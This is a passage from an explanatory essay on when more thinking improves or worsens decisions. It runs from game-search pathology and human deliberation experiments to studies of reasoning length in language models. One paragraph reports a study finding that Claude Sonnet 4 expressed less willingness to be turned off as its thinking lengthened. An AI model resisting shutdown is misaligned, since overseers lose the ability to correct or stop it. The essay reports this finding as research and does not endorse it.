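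Real reasoners don't always meet the conditions. They may trust a faulty model, as in the experiments on planning too far ahead, or they may draw the wrong conclusions from correct estimates. Other people may also react to the thinking itself, for example by taking offence at a friend who needs an hour to decide whether to help.

### Games in which deeper search gives worse moves

In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered games in which a program plays worse the further it looks ahead. This was surprising because deeper search had steadily improved chess and draughts programs.

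Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented to study how quickly programs search. It starts with a large board on which each square belongs, at random, to one of the two players. The first player cuts the board vertically into equal strips and keeps one. The second cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece. They take turns in this way until a single square remains, and its owner wins.

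A program can estimate its chances in any position by counting how many of the remaining squares are its own. To look several moves ahead, it makes this estimate for every position it could reach, then works backwards, assuming each player will choose the move that looks best for them. Most chess programs at the time used some version of this method, which is called minimax.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, measured how often a program picked a winning move over a losing one. He also tested a variant of the game with the same rules but a different starting board, on which positions one move apart tend to be similarly strong. Each figure comes from 3,200 games with seven moves left.

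| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game, 2 strips | Pearl's game, 5 strips | Variant, 5 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When players cut the board into five strips, looking ahead five moves instead of one lowers the program's accuracy most of the way to the 50 per cent it would get by tossing a coin. Looking ahead six moves brings it close enough to the end of the game to be right every time. So an agent that can't search that far may do best by searching very little.

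Minimax treats estimates as if they were facts, and Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) show in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* how this can increase errors. Suppose every position is a win or a loss, a program misjudges one position in ten, and a player has two possible moves. If both moves win, the program will call the position a loss only if it misjudges both, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If only one wins, the error rate is 9 per cent. But if both lose, misjudging either one makes the position look like a win, and the error rate is 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the program had judged the position directly, without looking at the moves.

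An ideal reasoner would allow for this, because the best-looking of several moves is often one it has overrated. Nau tried something similar by treating each estimate as a probability of winning and combining the probabilities, instead of passing the best one back. With this method, deeper search no longer did harm in Pearl's game, and the program chose the right move significantly more often than minimax did. But it won only slightly more games in a tournament of 3,200. Zuckerman and colleagues designed a program that tracks its likely error and stops searching where more depth would increase it.

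Chess programs largely avoid the harm that deeper search can cause. One probable reason is that a single move usually changes a chess position only a little, as in Nau's variant. If most of the positions along a line of play are good, the line is probably good, so one mistaken estimate matters less. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, built this similarity between positions into a mathematical model in a way that matched chess, and it prevented the harm from deeper search. Another reason, suggested by Pearl, is that chess games can end suddenly. When a program finds a checkmate, the result is certain, and this corrects the estimates around it.

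Consistent errors also do less damage than random ones. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of chess endings with a king and rook against a king, in which deeper search made the program's estimates less accurate but its moves better. The errors shifted all the estimates in the same direction, so the best move still ranked highest.

Even in real games, searching deeper sometimes leads to worse decisions. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, tests have found this in 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of the chess endgame positions examined, and in 19.7 per cent of positions in a sliding-tile puzzle, which has no opponent. In a version of the African game Kalah with enough possible moves, deeper search led to worse decisions throughout the game. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) investigated which combinations of factors matter most to whether this happens.

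### A second thought that needs a third

Thinking can also make a decision worse when an agent discovers an important fact but stops before discovering the next one. In a discussion of Richard Ngo's definition of intelligence, a reader imagined three levels of insight that lead to actions worth 10, −10 and 20.

For example, a hiker who doesn't think much follows the marked path and gets home for dinner, which is worth 10. A second hiker thinks more and notices that she could save an hour by crossing a frozen lake, but she falls through the ice and gets −10. A third hiker also thinks of the shortcut, but she remembers that the ice is thin in March and keeps studying the map until she finds a bridge, which gets her 20.

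The second hiker has thought more than the first and done worse. This doesn't contradict the result about ideal reasoners, because an ideal reasoner at the second level would know that clever shortcuts often have a drawback she hasn't thought of yet. She would lower her estimate for the lake and keep to the path unless she had time to check. Her shortcuts would then help her on average, even if one occasionally went badly. People don't always make this adjustment when they have just had a clever idea.

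If the hiker knows that her insights tend to come in this order, she should either think the decision through or not start. As with the two simulations, stopping halfway can waste time, but here it can also lead to a worse decision.

The two views of intelligence describe the second hiker differently. If she always stopped at the second insight, in all kinds of situations, she would be less intelligent than the first hiker by Legg and Hutter's measure, however sophisticated her reasoning. Ngo was willing to accept this. If more of a usually helpful ability made an agent do worse across a wide range of environments, he would say it made the agent less intelligent. The reader preferred a definition that left open whether smarter agents get better results, so that researchers could find out. Both thought a good definition based on thought processes would be useful, and Ngo thought it would be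 more useful than one based on results, even if the two ranked every agent in the same order.

### Deliberation in people

Researchers have long disagreed about whether expert players look further ahead than beginners or just recognise good moves faster. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is simple enough to model, but players still benefit from planning ahead.

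Researchers wrote a program that chooses moves by searching ahead, ignores moves that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern on the board. They then adjusted it to match each person's moves and recorded how far ahead it searched. In the laboratory, thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated search depth increased with practice. Data from more than a million users of a mobile app showed the same relationship between skill and depth.

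This is good evidence that experts plan more deeply, at least in this game. The depth was estimated with a model, because nobody can watch a player's search directly, but the model also predicted how long people took and where they looked. It is less clear how much of the experts' success came from depth. They also remembered positions more accurately and overlooked fewer patterns, and Nau's results suggest that searching further helps most when the agent can already judge positions well.

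More intelligent people also seem to spend more time on hard problems. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data from 650 participants in a large brain-imaging project who had solved increasingly difficult pattern-completion puzzles. Those with higher intelligence scores were quicker on the easy puzzles but took longer on the difficult ones. In computer simulations of the participants' brains, weaker synchrony between regions made decisions faster and more likely to be premature.

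The study doesn't show that taking longer made anyone more intelligent. People who can't see how to start on a puzzle have little reason to keep looking at it, while those who are making progress may be one step from correcting a wrong answer. Another minute's thought is worth more to the second group, so we would expect them to take longer even if slowness itself didn't help them.

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed the opposite, that people make complicated choices better when they don't deliberate. In a well-known experiment published in 2006, he and his colleagues gave participants descriptions of four imaginary cars. Good features made up 75 per cent of the best car's description and 25 per cent of the worst car's. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When the descriptions covered only four features, the people who had deliberated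 did at least as well as the distracted group. When they covered twelve, about 60 per cent of the distracted group picked the best car, compared with roughly a quarter of those who had deliberated. Dijksterhuis concluded that unconscious thought handles large amounts of information better than conscious thought does.

Later experiments gave mixed results, so Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the test with 399 people under the conditions that earlier work suggested most favoured the effect. They found no advantage for the distracted group. When they combined the results of previous studies, the advantage appeared only in small ones, where chance differences are largest.

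The failed replication removes the main evidence that deliberation harms complicated choices, but it doesn't show that four more minutes of deliberation help. Many participants may have settled on a favourite while still reading about the cars. If so, neither further thought nor solving anagrams was likely to improve their choice.

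## What extended thinking does for language models

Nobody could see how much the people in Dijksterhuis's experiment actually deliberated about the cars. With a language model, researchers can count the tokens in the reasoning trace, and lengthen or shorten the trace to see how the answers change. Developers often let users choose how much test-time compute a model uses, which is the computation it does while answering a question rather than during training. More test-time compute lets models solve many problems they otherwise couldn't, but in some experiments it has lowered their accuracy.

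### Why written steps add ability

A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but if every step of a calculation depends on the one before, a single pass can complete only a limited number of steps. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the first layer with the result of the previous pass. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could in principle run a chain of 100,000 layers, although each pass has to transmit its result to the next as a token.

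Suppose five coloured cups stand in a row, and you have to work out their final order after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. With pen and paper this is easy, because you can write down the order after each instruction, and each line depends only on the line above and the next instruction. Without paper, you could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions would take three rounds and a thousand would take ten. Because the number of rounds grows with the list, a language model with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few, unless there is a much quicker method. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

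If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for lists of every length by answering at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a transformer can solve it if it writes down a step for each instruction. The paper also proves, more generally, that with T written steps a transformer can carry out any calculation that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the paper's construction, each token records the output of one gate, and the network reads the inputs for the next gate from earlier tokens.

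Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the networks were usually right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, they did well. To check whether the steps helped only by giving the networks more information about the task during training, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in. Those networks still did badly. But the same kind of training was enough for adding up a reasonably short list of numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by seven, a task that doesn't need a long chain of steps.

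The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. It also applies to lists that can grow without limit, whereas most questions people ask a language model are fairly short. Even so, written steps help most on short questions that seem to need a chain of calculations. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models that don't normally write a hidden trace. Each model answered the same questions both directly and after writing out steps. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

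| Test | 7B, direct | 7B, with steps | 32B, direct | 32B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 23.1% | 91.1% | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8% | 84.3% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (academic and general knowledge) | 74.1% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

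Writing out the steps raised the three models' scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests and by at most 4.6 on the knowledge and science tests. Kurtulush also found that models answering directly did worse on questions that needed more steps in sequence, but the number of steps made little difference when the models wrote them out.

This fits the theory, but steps may also have added so little on the knowledge and science tests because the models had seen some of the questions in training and remembered the answers. The programming scores are odd, since the smaller model beats the larger one when both answer directly. These scores may partly reflect how the models laid out their programs.

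### Naturally long traces and imposed length

Researchers have studied the effect of longer thinking in two ways. Some let the model think without setting a length, then compare its short traces with its long ones. Others deliberately vary how much the model thinks and measure the difference.

The first method can be misleading. Suppose a model spots a neat solution to a problem on half its attempts, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90 per cent of the time. On the other attempts it misses the neat solution, writes 5,000 tokens and is right 60 per cent of the time. The longer attempts are less accurate, but stopping them at 1,000 tokens would probably lower their accuracy further. Similarly, patients who spend longest in hospital tend to be in the worst health, but sending them home early wouldn't make them healthier. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty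 between questions, but not differences between attempts, such as whether the model spots the neat solution.

Only the second method tests the effect of length directly. Researchers can choose a higher effort setting, ask for a certain number of tokens, cut the trace short, or keep the model from finishing, usually by replacing the marker that ends the trace with the word "Wait". The model then has to continue reasoning that was already complete, and it may have seen little text like that in training, so any drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the length. Effort settings are more natural, but developers don't publish exactly how they work, so a higher setting may change more than the length.

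The two methods can give opposite results. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to several models at least 30 times each and measured how consistent their errors were. Like Gigerenzer and Brighton, they split error into bias and variance. If a model gives the same wrong answers to the same 40 questions out of 100 on every attempt, its error is all bias. If it gets each question right on some attempts and wrong on others, much more of its error is variance.

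On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to each question by whether the reasoning trace was shorter or longer than usual. Errors were much less consistent among the answers with longer traces, although accuracy was about the same. But when they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

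Hägele and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Their results with larger reasoning budgets suggest a different explanation, at least for GPQA. When a model is unsure how to solve a problem, it may both write more and give more varied answers. The difference between naturally short and long traces was also much larger than the effect of changing the budget. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may help because it gives the model more chances to go back and correct mistakes.

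### Gains, and losses from forced thinking

Effort settings can make a large difference to a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored more than three times as high at maximum effort as at low effort, perhaps because a model that thinks more between moves can learn more from each one. But it scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With the adapter, Astra's score was already close to perfect without any reasoning effort, so more effort could add little, and going from high to maximum slightly lowered the score.

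Forcing a model to keep thinking can reduce its accuracy much more. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the "Wait" method on three small models trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, normally wrote an average of 385 tokens on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and got 82.2 per cent right. Its score rose to 87.3 per cent when it was forced to write about 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens, more than 40 times its usual length. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models, and for all three on two harder mathematics tests.

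Ghosal and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by the spread of the model's answers. Imagine a darts player whose throws centre on a point 3 centimetres to the left of the target. If all her throws land close together, she nearly always misses. If they spread out more, some will land on the target by chance, but if they spread out too far, few will land anywhere near it. In their mathematical version, the throws follow a bell curve and so does the reward for landing near the target:

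average reward = (1 / (s√(2π))) × e^(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance from the centre of the throws to the target, and s² is the variance of the throws plus the variance of the reward curve. The average reward is greatest when s equals d. If d is 3 centimetres and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the average reward is 0.010 when the throws have a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. It rises to 0.081 at 2.8 centimetres and falls to 0.038 at 10 centimetres.

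The small model's answers became more varied as it wrote more. Their entropy rose from 0.23 at its usual length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by randomness.

Their explanation of the fall is more convincing than their explanation of the rise. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and countless wrong ones, and near misses get no credit, so random answers would seldom be right. The model may instead have found some of its mistakes when it checked its work, then started to introduce new ones. Moreover, on the effectiveness view, an agent that gets more problems right has improved at the task, whatever the cause.

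Ghosal and colleagues found a better use for the extra tokens by having the small model write several independent traces, about 16,000 tokens in total, and taking the most common answer. Accuracy rose about 10 percentage points above its usual level, instead of falling about 12 below it. Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, because mistakes that differ between attempts don't outvote it.

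Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, applied the "Wait" method to two larger models and recorded when answers changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. Their main test was 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. They report that DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2 per cent right with 500 tokens, 55.8 per cent with 12,000 and 54.9 per cent with 16,000. They also report that changes from wrong to right were more common at first, but changes from right to wrong were more common from about 7,000 tokens.

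The published counts of these changes can't be correct. From 1,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues list 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 111 right answers on a test with only 60 problems. The drop in accuracy at the end is about half a problem. The study therefore gives some evidence that gains shrink as the trace gets longer, but very little that answers get worse.

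Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the "Wait" method caused the decline. In traces that passed 8,000 tokens without forcing, accuracy fell with length by about as much as in the forced traces. This is only weak evidence that the method wasn't the cause, because a model naturally writes more on problems it finds hard.

### Distracting tasks

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy. They varied the length of thinking by giving the Claude and open models a token limit and an instruction such as "think harder", and by using the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models. They also studied natural variation by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length.

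In their simplest task, Gema and colleagues told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of code, and asked how many fruits it had. With little or no thinking, Claude Opus 4 nearly always answered correctly. When they made it think longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical distractions and to about 80 per cent with code. In its traces, it kept returning to the irrelevant details, sometimes after considering the right answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped more, from 70 to 30 per cent with five mathematical distractions, but only when the researchers compared naturally short and long traces.

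OpenAI's o3 was harder to distract, but it had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous problems. One question says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, which is one. When a question looked like a well-known paradox, the models tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

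In another task, the models predicted students' grades from details of their lives, of which hours of study was the best clue. When Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Gema and colleagues largely fixed this by including a few examples of other students and their grades. Without examples, the model did better when it relied mainly on one good clue, much as the take-the-best rule does, than when it analysed every clue at length.

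The models also attempted logic puzzles in which a series of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house. When the models chose how long to think, longer traces were less accurate for all three models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. When Gema and colleagues imposed more thinking, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while DeepSeek-R1's fell. The models may therefore have written longer traces because they were already struggling, so the extra length may not have caused all the errors.

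Gema and colleagues' fifth type of failure concerns a model's answers to questions about itself. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it was willing to be turned off, the share of answers expressing willingness fell from 60 to 47 per cent as thinking increased. For o3 it rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent. These questions have no factually correct answer, so Claude Sonnet 4's decline isn't a loss of accuracy.

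Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, stayed high as the models thought for longer. It also stayed high on a version with irrelevant sentences added, so distractions don't always lower accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues found a large drop on GSM8K, but they used much smaller models and repeatedly prevented them from finishing. Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks where longer thinking lowers accuracy, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

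Some of the largest reported losses from extended thinking are in reasoning about what other people believe. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a test called HiToM, in which people move objects around and sometimes deceive each other. An easy question asks where a pumpkin really is. The hardest ask about a chain of beliefs, such as where Emma thinks Owen thinks Olivia thinks Ethan thinks it is. o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. On two tests with shorter chains of beliefs, the effort setting made almost no difference.

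Part of this loss may have come from a limit on output. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, around the length at which such a limit would cut them off. If a model was cut off before it answered, thinking would appear to have hurt its performance. Cut-off answers could also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.706 when Gong and colleagues stopped its thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

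Gong and colleagues think models also go wrong by searching for reasons to pick one of the listed answers, instead of working out what each person saw. When they removed the list, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Removing it also helped Qwen3-8B when it reasoned at length, but made it slightly worse when it answered directly. These results support their explanation, although going through a long list of options also uses up tokens.

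### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They made it harder by adding disks, which increases the number of moves required. They compared pairs of models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, that were similar except that the first wrote a long trace before answering.

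On the easiest puzzles, the models without long traces did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the models with long traces did better. On the hardest puzzles, both fell to zero accuracy, although the models with long traces reached zero at a higher level of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as evidence of a fundamental limit on what such models can do.

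*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the design of the test may have caused the collapse. Its human co-author thanks the language model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", but readers can check its main arguments themselves. One is that the models may have reached their output limits. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Even at five tokens a move, the fifteen-disk solution would take over 160,000 tokens, more than these models could write in one reply.

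Small errors also add up over a long list of moves, as they do in long forecasts. Even a model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle only about 36 per cent of the time. A person who knows the method perfectly could fail in the same way. The comment recommends accepting solutions in other forms. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether a model knows the method without requiring it to write out every move.

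The comment also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. It is unfair to mark a model down for failing to solve such a puzzle. But this objection covers only the impossible crossings, and the limit on output matters only when the solution is long, so neither explains failures on puzzles with short solutions.

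The comment's third objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes a great many moves, but a simple rule gives every one, so someone who knows the rule doesn't need to search. A river-crossing puzzle may take far fewer moves but require the player to look ahead and abandon plans that lead nowhere. A model that fails at both may fail for different reasons.

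These objections seriously weaken the claim of a fundamental limit, but have much less effect on the finding that long traces helped on medium-difficulty puzzles and were unnecessary on easy ones. That finding is roughly what we would expect from the value of computation.

### Older and newer models

Of the results above, only the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a model released in 2026. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3, both from 2025, and Gong and colleagues also used o3 for their main result about effort settings. Hägele and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Ghosal and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters.

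These older results show what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often a newer model fails in the same ways. A developer could train a model to ignore irrelevant statements, or to stop once it has checked its answer, without changing the number of layers. But training can't remove the limit on how many dependent steps fit into a single pass, so even a well-trained model of this kind would need to write down its intermediate results on long enough problems.

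## Telling deep reasoning from long reasoning

A snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it get out? Here are two invented reasoning traces for this problem.

| Trace | Step | Could it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Long | The snail gains 1 metre every 24 hours. | Yes |
| Long | The well is 10 metres deep, so the snail gets out on day 10. | Yes |
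| Long | In other words, each day and night together take it 1 metre higher. | No |
| Long | Ten of these gains make 10 metres, which is the depth of the well. | No |
| Long | So although it slips back every night, the snail gets out on day 10. | No |
| Short | The snail gains 1 metre every 24 hours, so it gets out on day 10. | Yes |
| Short | Check: it starts day 8 at 7 metres and climbs 3, so it gets out on day 8. | Yes |

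The long trace contains two steps that lead to an answer, followed by repetitions of that answer. The short trace includes a check of the same answer, which shows that the snail reaches the top before it can slip back. Thinking is worthwhile if it could change the action, so the check would have been worth making even if it had confirmed the answer, day 10.

Marking the steps is easy in an invented example, but a real model's text can be misleading. The model might have settled on day 8 before it wrote the check, or it might do useful computation while its text only repeats earlier sentences. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't depend on how thoughtful a trace looks.

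### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a formal measure, logical depth, that separates the length of a piece of text from the work needed to produce it. In a common version of the definition, the depth of a string x is

depth(x) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program

Without the limit on program length, we could always use a program that contains x and simply prints it. The small allowance, s, stops the measure from depending on a program that is one bit shorter than the alternatives but takes a million times as long to run.

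Consider three strings of a million digits each. The first is all zeros, the second is random, and the third lists the positions of the planets on each day for many years. The random string has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that its shortest program is the longest of the three. But that program runs quickly, as does the one for the zeros, so neither string is deep. The table of planets is deep because a fairly short program can produce it from the laws of motion and the planets' starting positions, but only after a great deal of calculation. Bennett used a table like this to explain why depth is valuable. Someone who has the table doesn't need to calculate the positions again.

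Bennett's definition is about strings and programs, so applying it to reasoning traces is only an analogy. The analogy fits the restatements in the long trace, which add words but need hardly any further computation. It doesn't fit the answer, because a tiny program can print "day 8", which therefore has almost no logical depth however hard it was to find. Nobody can calculate logical depth exactly, for the same reason as with Kolmogorov complexity. Logical depth also differs from goal depth, search depth and layer depth. Bennett's definition shows that length and depth can differ, but we need experiments to find out how they differ in language models.

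### Comparing traces that follow the same plan

In raw data, a model's longer traces are often less accurate, partly because it writes more on attempts that are going badly. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to remove this effect by comparing traces that follow the same plan. They gave each of 25 models the same question many times and let it answer normally. From its answers they picked pairs in which one trace was at least one and a half times as long as the other, but both took the same approach. They then calculated

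difference = accuracy of the longer traces − accuracy of the shorter traces

The researchers blanked out the numbers in the traces so that a language model couldn't judge by the answers, then had it decide whether two traces followed the same plan. For the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a program first checked that both traces performed the same operations in the same order of dependence. The competition problems in MATH-500 don't allow that check, so the result for them relies on the language model's judgement. Wang and Reid had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 6,065 of those pairs again.

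| Models, on MATH-500 | Difference | Difference with the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.005 | −0.007 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +0.019 | +0.032 |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.004 | −0.024 |

When Wang and Reid held the plan constant, longer traces from the independently trained reasoning models were only half a percentage point less accurate. Without that control, length had looked much more harmful. For Qwen3-4B, one of these models, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. The apparent harm from length therefore came mostly from other differences between attempts.

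Longer traces were more accurate in two cases. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gained about 2 percentage points on MATH-500, and one of them gained 4.6 on GSM8K. Similar models that other groups trained from the same starting point with the same teacher gained nothing, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to a quirk of the released models. Among the non-reasoning models, Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points on GSM8K, and a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode switched off gained 4.6. On MATH-500, the result for non-reasoning models changed from no clear effect to a loss of 2.4 points when the second judge chose the pairs, so it is much less secure than the result for reasoning models.

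Wang and Reid had a language model label the purpose of the extra text without showing it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where the longer trace won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common when the longer trace won, both for the DeepSeek models and for the independently trained ones. For the DeepSeek models, substituting the answer back into the problem was also more common. This is the difference between the two snail traces. But these results are correlations, and a model may be more likely to check its work when it already understands the problem.

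Holding the plan fixed also leaves out one of the main benefits of thinking. Suppose a model abandons a hopeless plan partway through and finds a better one. Its trace doesn't match a short trace that kept to the bad plan, so the comparison can't count the improvement. The difference of −0.005 therefore applies only to spending more words on one approach.

### Rewriting the same reasoning

Wang and Reid also changed the length of traces directly. They had a language model rewrite a model's own trace in a short version and a long one, keeping the same facts and operations. They then blanked out the numbers, gave the original model the question with one of the rewritten traces, and asked it to finish the sentence "The answer is". Across four models and eight tests, the longer version gave higher accuracy in 25 of the 32 combinations, according to at least one of two methods of checking that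 the rewriting had preserved the reasoning. When a language model did this check, the typical gain was 1 to 4 percentage points.

Some results were far outside that range. The longer version raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on a letter-joining task and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6 points on a coin-tracking task. The two checking methods also disagreed in some cases, and the one based on the structure of the calculations gave gains three to four times as large.

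Blanking out the numbers probably favours the longer versions. A short trace such as "6 + 8 = 14" becomes a row of blanks and symbols, while a longer one still mentions that somebody bought toys and gave some away. When Wang and Reid used a stricter method that removed every number and every symbol for a number, the advantage of the longer versions grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size. They conclude that the wording helps the model reconstruct the reasoning. That seems right, but a model that can see its own numbers may need the wording less. In another test, they shortened traces from about 300 words to about 27 while keeping the reasoning, and detected no loss of accuracy on 300 problems.

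Padding a short trace with fluent but irrelevant text tests more directly whether extra tokens help by themselves. On GSM8K, padding changed the accuracy of six models by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Reasoning of about the same length beat padding in all six, by 2 to 25 points. Wang and Reid say that padding recovers none of the benefit of longer reasoning, which is true of most of the models, but Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points from it.

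### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, looked inside the network instead of at the text. (This is neither of the Chens mentioned earlier.) Their measure, the deep-thinking ratio, is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in the last layers. They calculate it in four steps:

1. For each token the model writes, take the internal values after every layer and convert them into a prediction of the next token, using the same conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer.
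2. Measure the distance between each layer's prediction and the final one.
3. Find the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. If that layer comes at least 85 per cent of the way through the network, count the token as a deep-thinking token.
4. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the total number of tokens.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the uncertainty of two predictions with the uncertainty of their average:

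distance(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H is entropy, measured in bits. Suppose the final layer gives the token "8" a probability of 90 per cent and "10" a probability of 10 per cent. If an early layer reverses these probabilities, the distance is about 0.53. If a later layer gives "8" 60 per cent and "10" 40 per cent, the distance is about 0.09, so the prediction has settled. In a network with 36 layers, a token counts as deep if its prediction first settles at layer 31 or later. In Chen and colleagues' example, words such as "and" tend to settle early, while tokens that follow an equals sign settle late.

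This calculation counts a token as settled at the first layer that comes close, even if later layers move away again. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the most likely token to stay the same from the settling layer onwards. By this definition, the share of tokens that settle in the last quarter of the layers ranges from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B. A high share may therefore reflect how a network uses its layers more than how hard it is thinking.

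Chen and colleagues tested the ratio with eight versions of reasoning models, counting each effort setting as a separate version, on three mathematics competitions and the science test GPQA. They collected 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five equal groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy of each group. Over all 32 combinations of model and test, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio, −0.594 for the length of the trace, and 0.605 for self-certainty, the best measure of the model's confidence.

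The ratio's advantage in these averages isn't large, since preferring shorter traces would give a correlation of 0.594. The ratio also had a negative correlation in two of the 32 combinations, both on the 2024 AIME competition. The correlations were −0.192 for gpt-oss-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

Using only five groups makes the correlations look stronger than the link between an answer's ratio and whether that answer is right. Suppose that, from the lowest-ratio group to the highest, the answers are right 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 per cent of the time. If the groups' ratios are evenly spaced, the correlation is a perfect 1, although knowing an answer's group hardly helps predict whether it is right. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they sorted the answers to each question separately. If they didn't, part of the correlation could come from easy questions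 that happen to produce high ratios.

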